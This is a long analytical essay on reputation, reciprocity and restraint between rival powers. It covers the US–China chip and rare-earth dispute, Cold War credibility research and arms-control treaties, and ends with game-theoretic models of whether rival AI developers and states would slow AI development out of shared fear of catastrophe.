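Suppose that only one stubborn-looking player in ten is really tough. A normal rival then has a reason to hold out, because its opponent may be soft. With a discount rate r of 0.05, it can hold out for 46 periods before giving in, and a payoff of 1 received that late is worth only 0.1 now. Normal players therefore gain little by imitating the tough type. Any contract that gives each player between 0.1 and 1.9, out of a total of 2, can result. Wolitzky proves a general version for a wide range of games.

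The outcome depends on how common soft types are compared with tough ones, and outsiders can't easily judge that. Past conduct may change a rival's belief about which type it faces. A power that has often threatened and then backed down gives its rival a reason to wait next time, even if its latest threat is sincere.

Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) had people play Abreu and Gul's game with some obstinate types, and found that the other participants copied those types, as the model predicts. They also found signs that some people gave way to the obstinate types in their opening demands. The model leaves out such people, whose presence makes imitating stubbornness more rewarding and more likely to end the bargaining quickly.

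### Chips against rare earths

The dispute between the United States and China over AI chips and critical minerals comes close to a bilateral monopoly. American companies design most of the advanced chips that China wants, and Washington controls their export. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also holds about 94 per cent of the market for permanent magnets, according to an estimate in HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*. Many of these magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in cars, phones and missiles.

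In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. HotNews.ro, relaying the BBC, reports that a Ford plant in Chicago stopped production because it had no magnets. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April and allowed them again in July. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the July decision to the supply of magnets. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

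Both sides escalated again that autumn. In late September Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. In October China widened its rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). At the end of October Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce that suspended both sides' latest measures for a year.

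AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) described how the Chinese controls would return automatically when the truce expired. Schelling would have recognised China's advantage, because the threat would take effect unless someone acted to stop it. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

A week later the US Commerce Department released a new chip rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen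 Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

Five days after the summit, China still extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods. On 30 November China announced export controls on some humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls these controls a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions in July. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in December.

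### Did earlier conduct change the terms?

China's controls in 2025 clearly affected the terms. Washington had learned that Beijing would use them even if they hurt its own exporters. But the controls could have had the same effect just by stopping factories, even if Washington's view of China's character had not changed. Reputation would be a better explanation if Washington had later made similar concessions in response to a threat alone. The November chip rule counts against this explanation, since Washington issued it while the threat of renewed controls was in place.

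Complaints of broken promises seem to have had less effect on the truce. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), Washington says that Beijing has broken its promise to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, yet the truce was still in force in early December. China complained about the chip rule but still extended its minerals suspension days later. Each government seems to have judged that the truce was worth more than punishing the breach it alleged, or at least that it could punish the breach elsewhere. In this they resemble the players in Farrell and Maskin's first example, who would rather forget an offence than impose a punishment that hurts both.

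The terms of the deal show the distrust more plainly. Bonnie Glaser, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that China had suspended only its restrictions aimed at the United States. Its general licensing system and its ban on exports to American military users remain in place. Either side can therefore resume the conflict quickly, and neither has to trust the other for more than a few weeks. The arrangement also hurts companies, which cannot plan supply chains around a two-month truce.

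In Abreu and Gul's model, a side that shows flexibility gives up the whole contested share. But Washington and Beijing have repeatedly shown flexibility on one issue while holding firm on another, so a concession on the H20 in 2025 didn't prevent a stricter chip rule in 2026. Splitting the dispute into separate issues may be one reason the standoffs have ended within months.

Both governments are also trying to find alternatives for themselves and limit the other's. The United States has urged other economies to find mineral supplies outside China. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, a Reuters report, cites a former senior Trump official who describes an American warning to companies about the risks of doing business in China as a way to gain leverage against Beijing's hold on minerals. The warning covers six Chinese decrees that, according to American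 officials, affect where companies buy their supplies. Katten reports that the November chip rule mainly aims to stop Chinese companies renting American computing power from data centres in third countries, which would close off one of China's alternatives.

If either side secures its own supply of what it now buys from the other, it can refuse harsh demands, but it will also have less to fear from retaliation. China could stop a factory in Chicago only because Ford had nowhere else to buy the magnets. If the United States had its own supply, it would be harder to bully, but China would lose one of its few ways to retaliate against new American chip rules.

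## Did reputation restrain the superpowers?

The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other for more than four decades. Their rivalry gives a longer record of how reputation affects two dominant powers than the few years in which Washington and Beijing have traded threats over chips and minerals.

Two kinds of reputation appear in that record. A state has a reputation for resolve if others believe it will risk war rather than give way, and a reputation for keeping its word if they believe it will honour its promises. A reputation for resolve may hold a rival back, but the state that wants one has to be ready to fight for it. A reputation for keeping its word gives a state a reason to hold itself back.

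### Why a small retreat might matter

Schelling argued during the Cold War that the United States had to stand firm even in places of little value, because Soviet leaders would judge its larger commitments by what it did there. He wrote in 1966 that 30,000 Americans had died in Korea to save face for their country, and that this was "undoubtedly worth it". According to *Selling Schelling Short*, an article on how later scholars have read him, he used "face" to mean what others expect a country to do next, not national pride.

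Suppose a challenger gains 1 if a state gives way to its demand and loses 3 if the state fights, so a demand is worthwhile only if the chance of a fight is below 25 per cent. The challenger thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state is resolute and always fights, and that an irresolute state would fight 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a fight is then 37 per cent, so the challenger makes no demand. If the state now backs down in another dispute, the challenger learns that the state is irresolute. The chance of a fight drops to 10 per cent, and the demand becomes worthwhile.

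All this assumes that a state's resolve is the same in every dispute. If the challenger sees only a 40 per cent chance that the earlier retreat is relevant to the present dispute, it puts the chance of a fight at about 26 per cent and still stays away. Schelling knew that a state's conduct in one dispute might reveal little about its resolve in another. He thought that if the Soviet Union could take California unopposed, it would never believe that the United States would defend Oregon, but he doubted that Washington could tie itself to Pakistan as closely as to Britain.

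### What the archives show

Scholars have found little of this kind of reasoning in the historical record. Ted Hopf reported in 1994 that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in peripheral regions.

Mercer offered a psychological explanation in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), arguing that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rivals are pleased and assume that it had no choice, so it doesn't gain a reputation for weakness. When it stands firm, they conclude that it is stubborn. On this account, a country can gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies but can hardly lose one, so it has little reason to fight for it.

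In 2005 Daryl Press examined whether leaders judge an adversary's threats by its record or by its power and interests at the time. In the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis, he found that leaders considered power and interests and hardly ever mentioned the record. Of these cases, Berlin is the hardest to reconcile with Schelling's argument. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev let his deadlines for the Western powers pass, yet Western governments took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew.

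In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) raised two objections. First, past conduct works by changing beliefs about what an opponent cares about. Once leaders have concluded that a rival cares about Berlin, they may say that it does without recalling how they learned it. Second, leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information such as troop movements, whereas past conduct matters most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start one.

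Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez believed that Britain had preferred to negotiate since the Suez crisis of 1956, and that it had recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. A historian who read only the papers written after the invasion would find no sign of this reasoning. In a later essay, *What American Credibility Myth* (2016), they added the example of Saddam Hussein, who cited the American withdrawal from Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983 as evidence that the United States would not accept heavy losses.

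The first objection makes the theory hard to refute from documents. If leaders discuss only an opponent's interests, a sceptic can count this as evidence against the theory, but a believer can reply that the opponent's record shaped the leaders' view of those interests.

### Counting two centuries of disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore did a statistical analysis, using a list of 2,332 militarised incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. A country that yielded in a dispute without using force got a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year, and the score then fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero. They also allowed for other influences on conflict, including power, distance, alliances and democracy.

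| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the rival to which it had yielded | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenges over territory only | More than 15 times as high |
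| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

States outside a dispute therefore also drew lessons from it, though weaker ones than the rival that had won. A retreat over a non-territorial issue had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges. A state's record still mattered after a new leader took office. This makes it less likely that a change of government renews doubt about a state's type, a possibility that the theory of fading reputations allows.

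Countries that yield could also differ from others in ways that attract challenges. The result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, which rules out permanent differences but not temporary ones. For example, a revolution could make a government both more willing to yield and more tempting to attack. The evidence that a past victory helps is weaker, since the benefit disappears unless the analysis accounts for how many disputes a country has been in. Because the data cover states of every size over nearly two centuries, they are only indirect evidence about two superpowers.

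Opinion has nonetheless moved away from the sceptics. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of more recent books, describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters, but criticises scholars for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation.

### When the rival is the audience

Schelling used the term "continuous negotiations" for bargaining between two sides that expect to face each other again over other issues. A concession then weakens a side in later bargaining with the same rival, rather than with other parties. *Selling Schelling Short* argues that his critics took remarks about the United States and the Soviet Union as claims about all states, and that reputation matters most when the same two rivals keep meeting. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, in which reputation has a weaker effect on bystanders.

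A reputation for resolve can survive without third parties to observe it, but it also gives each side a reason to fight over places that it doesn't otherwise value. In 1965 a US Defense Department memo attributed 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, and 30 per cent to the direct benefits of keeping South Vietnam from communism. After South Vietnam fell, President Gerald Ford used force when Cambodia seized an American container ship, partly to show that the United States was still resolute. Mikhail Gorbachev later described damage to the Soviet reputation as one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan.

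Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that costs like those of the Korean War were easier to justify when repeated confrontation with the Soviet Union was certain, but call them exorbitant for the United States of 2016. This accounting of costs also omits most of the people harmed in the superpowers' wars, who were Koreans, Vietnamese and Afghans.

Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found in 2010 that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. This suggests a possible vicious circle, in which one side's victory earns it a reputation for resolve and the other looks for a chance to restore its own. Several studies by Paul Huth and his co-authors found that states did worse against the same opponent after either bullying it or being conciliatory in earlier crises.

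### Three treaties

The superpowers could enforce their promises to each other only by direct reciprocity, and three of their agreements show how well this worked.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other means of its own | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
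| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same, with inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | The same, with inspections until 2020 and data exchanges until 2023 | It expired in 2026 |

The ABM Treaty protected the ability to retaliate, which is what a repeated game needs most. A power with a good missile defence might hope to strike first and stop the retaliation. Launch sites and large radars are also easy to see from space. In 1983, American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside its territory, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

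The United States stayed in the treaty, but it raised the matter year after year and made clear that it would not sign a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and its foreign minister admitted the violation. This resembles Farrell and Maskin's penance, in which the cheater accepts a loss and both sides go back to cooperating. But the Soviet concession took six years, and by then Gorbachev wanted better relations for other reasons.

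The treaty ended without a breach. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the United States needed defences against smaller states and terrorists. Russia called the decision a mistake and declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect, but it signed another arms treaty with Bush during the notice period. Withdrawing by the treaty's rules did the United States little harm at first. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin responded more harshly, presenting new weapons designed to get past American defences and blaming the withdrawal for them.

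The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which greatly helped verification because a single one was a violation. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. But photographs cannot show a missile's range, and the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some types, and at shorter range from a mobile one, and that together these tests produced a banned weapon. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire forbidden missiles.

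Washington responded with public accusations, then with research on a missile of its own, and in 2019 it withdrew. It left partly to punish the breach and partly to be free to compete with China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned kind. In such cases, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is enforcing an agreement or is glad of a reason to leave it.

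### Life after New START

New START limited warheads, which are hard to count because satellites cannot see how many a missile carries. Inspectors therefore checked a sample of missiles on up to 18 visits a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

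Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. For its last three years, the treaty rested on these unverified statements. Each side could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, so it could rule out a large build-up, but not extra warheads on existing missiles.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was grossly violating. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for early talks. Nearly eight months later, its spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp,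 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The main obstacle to a new treaty between the United States and Russia is now disagreement over which other countries it should cover, rather than mistrust of each other's promises. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate, given China's unrestricted build-up. Russia replies that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, while they have roughly 4,000 each.

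A third arsenal makes an agreement harder to reach. Two powers can both be satisfied with equal numbers. But if the United States insists on having at least as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on having at least as many as the United States and China combined, both demands can be met only if China has none. Real governments don't need to match both rivals exactly, but the more each fears that the other two will act together, the harder it is to find limits that all three will accept.

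Putin joined Trump and Xi at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports no concrete agreement beyond a pledge to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still follow several Cold War arrangements to prevent accidental war. They warn each other before certain missile launches, and each keeps a centre open around the clock for urgent messages. China has a launch-warning agreement with Russia but none with the United States, although it gave Washington notice of missile tests in 2024 and 2026.

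The arrangements that have survived are the ones that neither side gains by breaking. A government that launches a test missile wants its rival to know the launch isn't an attack, so it would send a warning even if its promises were worthless. Limits on warheads, where each side might like a few more than the other, have lapsed.

### Reputations that cover only part of a relationship

For years, the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty while reporting that Russia was complying with New START. In 2021, less than two years after the INF Treaty ended, the two countries extended New START for five years. This would be hard to explain if breaking one promise ruined a state's reputation in general.

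George Downs and Michael Jones explained the pattern in 2002. They argued that a state has many reputations, and that a breach should change what others expect only in similar cases. Other states would expect the offender to break another agreement if the same sort of pressure made it hard to keep and the offender valued it no more than the one it broke. When a government abandons an environmental treaty because of its cost to industry, its allies learn very little about whether it would defend them. The large territorial effect in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data suggests that a state's reputation for resolve is partly divided in the same way.

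Partial reputations weaken the restraint that an audience provides. If a power breaks its word to one small state over fishing rights, few others have reason to refuse it a loan or an alliance, however many of them are watching. Between only two powers, partial reputations give each less to fear from cheating on one issue, but they also make a quarrel over one treaty less likely to destroy the others, which may be why New START outlived the INF Treaty.

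### Why a strong power's promise of restraint is hard to believe

A power can also suffer from having no reputation for restraint. Todd Sechser argued in 2010 that strong states often fail when they threaten much weaker ones because the weaker side fears further demands if it gives in. A powerful state can easily make another demand later, and nothing it says today prevents this.

Suppose a strong power demands something worth 2 to a small state, which would lose 5 by fighting. If this were the only demand, the small state would give in. But if it expects yielding to bring three more demands of the same size, it would lose 8 in total by giving in, so it is better off fighting. The strong power would therefore gain if the small state believed a promise to make no more demands. Otherwise it has to ask for less or offer something in return. If each demand were worth 1, the small state would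 lose 4 in total and would accept.

Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Moscow wanted territory near Leningrad and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange. The Finnish government refused because it feared that one concession would lead to more, and the Soviet Union went to war. It won, but with far heavier losses than it had expected.

Dominant powers have a reason for restraint even if no one would punish them, because weaker parties that face ruthless demands learn to resist the next one. This reason is weaker when those parties have little to lose by yielding again or are too weak to cause much trouble by resisting.

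### Did the superpowers respond to each other in kind?

Treaties cover a small part of what two governments do to each other. To study the rest, political scientists use event data, which are news reports of one state's acts towards another, each scored from hostile to cooperative. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) combined three such collections to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used statistics to predict each country's behaviour towards another from its own earlier behaviour and from what the others did, including to third parties.

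Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) summarise the results in *Reciprocity in International Studies*. Each country tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and none became more cooperative when others treated it with hostility. All three also mostly continued their past behaviour. The United States responded in kind more than the Soviet Union did, although the United States became less consistent over time and the Soviet Union more so. Only the relationship between the two communist powers clearly reacted to the third power, as theories of coalitions among three might suggest. Hostility between them rose when the United States grew friendlier with either one.

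In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) describe the three powers' behavior toward one another as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Their book was more hopeful, finding that relations had improved by two steps forward and one step back, and concluding that major hostility would not return. Relations between Russia and the United States since 2014 have disproved that forecast.

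Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward studied the same three countries in 1990 and found no sign of short-term reciprocity. In their analysis, each government's conduct depended mainly on its own habits, and relations drifted back to their normal level after a crisis. Earlier studies of these powers also disagreed. Crescenzi and colleagues reproduce a list of 13, of which four found reciprocity in general, five found it only for some countries and four found none. The results depend on how researchers score events and on how long a period each observation covers, because weekly data don't capture a response that takes a foreign ministry six months to prepare.

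Goldstein showed in a 1995 model that weak reciprocity, in which a state returns only part of what it receives, works nearly as well as full reciprocity when both sides care a great deal about the future. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, punishing five in nine offences was enough when δ was 0.9, but at δ = 0.6 the rival has to punish five in six. A rival therefore has to respond more firmly to a government that expects to lose office soon than to a secure one.

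The superpowers also did not react to every provocation. Lebovic, in *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2003), found that both sometimes tolerated hostile acts, especially after a period of cooperation, and that for long periods the United States tolerated such acts when the Soviet Union did not. He takes this as support for the view that a dominant state can safely ignore small challenges. American patience therefore does not prove a cooperative reputation, since it may only have reflected strength.

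Misunderstanding between the superpowers did more damage than indifference to reputation. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, collapsed partly because each side believed the other was exploiting its restraint, much as two tit-for-tat players start retaliating against each other after one misreads a move.

Ward and Rajmaira (1992), in *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy*, used events from 1948 to 1988 and found that cooperation rose from 1985, when Gorbachev came to power, and that hostility stopped growing. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in 1987, so the gesture failed over that period. That December the two countries signed the INF Treaty. The moratorium may have persuaded some Americans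 that Gorbachev was serious, but its effect cannot be separated from that of his other concessions.

### Are two powers steadier than several?

In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each watches the other everywhere, so no region is too remote to matter and neither can expand unnoticed. Both are so much stronger than any other state that they can absorb even a large loss, as the United States did when China became communist in 1949. Neither depends on an ally that might desert it or drag it into a war.

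Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite in the same year. Five powers form ten pairs, and a country that opposes another on one matter may need it on the next. Governments also have limited attention. If they divide it equally among their rivals, a government with one rival gives it full attention, while a government with four gives each only a quarter. Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel can escalate only if it takes up a certain share of a government's attention, and that an arms race is slower when a rival's new weapons may be meant for someone else. Still, they expected a system of several powers to lose members in the long run.

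Close attention between two powers makes cheating easier to detect and retaliation more certain, which restrained duopolists in the laboratory, but it also turns a civil war in a distant country into a test of resolve. Waltz later accepted that the danger is overreaction with two powers and miscalculation with several. He preferred overreaction because it leads only to extra spending and limited wars, though people in Vietnam, where one of those wars was fought, would judge differently.

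The Cold War can't settle the matter, because it is one case. The two superpowers went about 45 years without fighting each other openly. If the risk of such a war had been 2 per cent a year, they would still have had about a 40 per cent chance of avoiding it for that long, so they may have needed only moderate luck. At 6 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 6 per cent.

Nuclear weapons make the inference harder. Both sides had them from 1949, so for nearly the whole period when two powers dominated, a war between them could have destroyed both. Schelling was concerned with reputation in this situation because a threat of nuclear war over a small country was hard to believe without some sign that the state making it would take risks. Nuclear weapons also make it harder to judge why the two sides kept their treaties. Neither side had much to gain by cheating on New START, since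 a hundred hidden warheads on top of 1,550 would not have let it escape retaliation. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that either government valued its reputation.

A few other cases involved either nuclear weapons or two dominant powers, but not both. Athens and Sparta dominated the Greek world and fought for most of the period from 431 to 404 BC. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999. All four had nuclear weapons, neither pair dominated the world, and both conflicts stayed limited. So few cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the fear of nuclear destruction did more than the number of powers to prevent a war between Washington and Moscow.

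## Do rival AI developers and states restrain one another?

Nuclear weapons restrained the superpowers because each could destroy the other. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could ruin everyone, including its makers, if they lose control of it. Rivals who share that fear have a reason to slow down even if nobody would retaliate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics of government intervention warned that it could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. Supporters also face the familiar problem that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

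### Two firms and a shared danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

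There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing capabilities stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

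Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the risk above it is a constant λ per unit of time. If both pace, they advance at speed g and never leave the threshold. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β). A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate x and faces a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − x) in total, so joint pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. The risk works like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth

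1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by slowing together, and λ is the risk of disaster they avoid. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, pacing is better if λ is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster per unit of time. The discount rate does not affect this condition, whereas two price-setting firms can collude only if they are patient enough. Patience does help if the risk grows with distance, because the worst dangers of a race then come later.

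### When racing, pacing or both can last

If λ is below this first cutoff, neither firm can rely on the other to pace. A firm that races from a level start is guaranteed at least the joint-racing payoff, because its rival can't go any faster and so can't increase the danger. Threats therefore can't deter a firm that prefers that payoff to pacing.

Both firms racing all the time is an equilibrium if the risk λ is below a second cutoff. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a moment, it avoids λ but gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because its rival doesn't slow down too. The leader therefore slows only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. Between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm prefers to pace only if the other does.

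The table uses the same numbers with r = 0.3.

| Risk above the threshold (λ) | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium strategies | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | Pacing fails without any delay |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 1.8 units of time |
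| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 4.6 units of time |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Pacing | Any |

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, so money spent on safety research could make rivals readier to slow down as well as reducing the danger directly. (The firms in the model can't speed up safety themselves.)

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races and the leader waits at some point until the two are level. The equilibrium also requires both to start close enough to safety. At λ = 0.2, two level firms that are 0.8 units of capability above the threshold would need to wait 1.6 units of time for safety to catch up, with a 28 per cent chance of disaster during the wait. Firms any further above the threshold do better to keep racing, so a call for pacing can come too late.

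### What other strategies could achieve

So far the firms have based their choices only on where they stand now. Fudenberg and Koh also let them respond to everything that has happened. If the risk never exceeds the second cutoff and pacing is worth at least as much as racing, the firms can then sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure from it. This is the same kind of threat as Friedman's permanent competition, and Farrell and Maskin's doubt applies here too, because once one firm has cheated, both may prefer to start pacing again.

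At low risk, permanent pacing is impossible, but the firms might still manage partial restraint. They will provably race forever if they also discount the future heavily enough, meaning that r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). This threshold is 1.7 in the example, so the proof applies only to firms that care little about what happens more than one or two units of time ahead.

They also limit the probability of disaster by any given date in every equilibrium where the firms start level on the threshold. A firm that pauses leaves its rival alone at the frontier, and the rival also has reason to avoid a disaster, so the pausing firm is guaranteed some minimum payoff. Knowing this, the rival can pause earlier and guarantee itself a higher minimum, and so on. Very dangerous conduct would leave the firms with less than they can guarantee themselves, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. This argument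 works only if safety advances at more than half the maximum speed and r is above α.

Cooperation between the firms doesn't always make anyone else safer. If r + λ is below α and λ lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can take turns at risky development in equilibrium, and both earn more than they would by pacing. In the example, λ = 0.15 allows this. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so they accept more danger than the public might, much as duopolists collude at their customers' expense.

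### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI developers often use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible to the rival, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed delay. A firm that starts racing in secret can build up a lead before its rival notices, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing in response. The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which a firm doesn't gain by cheating. At λ = 0.15, pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for more than 1.8 units of time.

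The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by hosting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a developer's research from within. This would help most when the risk is moderate. If λ is at least 0.25, a firm would pace whenever its rival did, even if it could hide everything, because the added danger of racing would outweigh the added growth.

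Between the two cutoffs, each firm holds back out of reciprocity, because its rival would otherwise race. Above the second, fear of a shared disaster is enough by itself to keep two pacing firms from racing. Fear is less useful for stopping a race that has begun. If two racing firms are level and one slows down alone, it falls behind without reducing the danger, because its rival still sets the frontier.

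The model assumes that both firms know the risk and agree about it. Suppose instead that one believes λ is 0.2 and the other believes it is 0.05. The second firm expects racing to be worth 6.7 and pacing 5, so it races whatever the first firm does, and no threat from the first firm would change that. One firm that thinks the risk is low can therefore prevent pacing between two developers. The same might be true with more than two, although Fudenberg and Koh analyse only two firms.

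### Would fear alone make states pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler game to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The states choose only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later, and any restraint comes from fear of losing control of the technology. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which keeps racing accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

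They find four situations. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both fear a rival's victory more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In a third case, called Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would. In the fourth, the stronger state pauses but the weaker one races, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

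Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing and that a stable pause is becoming more plausible. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month halt, and a poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But these are signs of public and expert opinion, and the game depends on what governments believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

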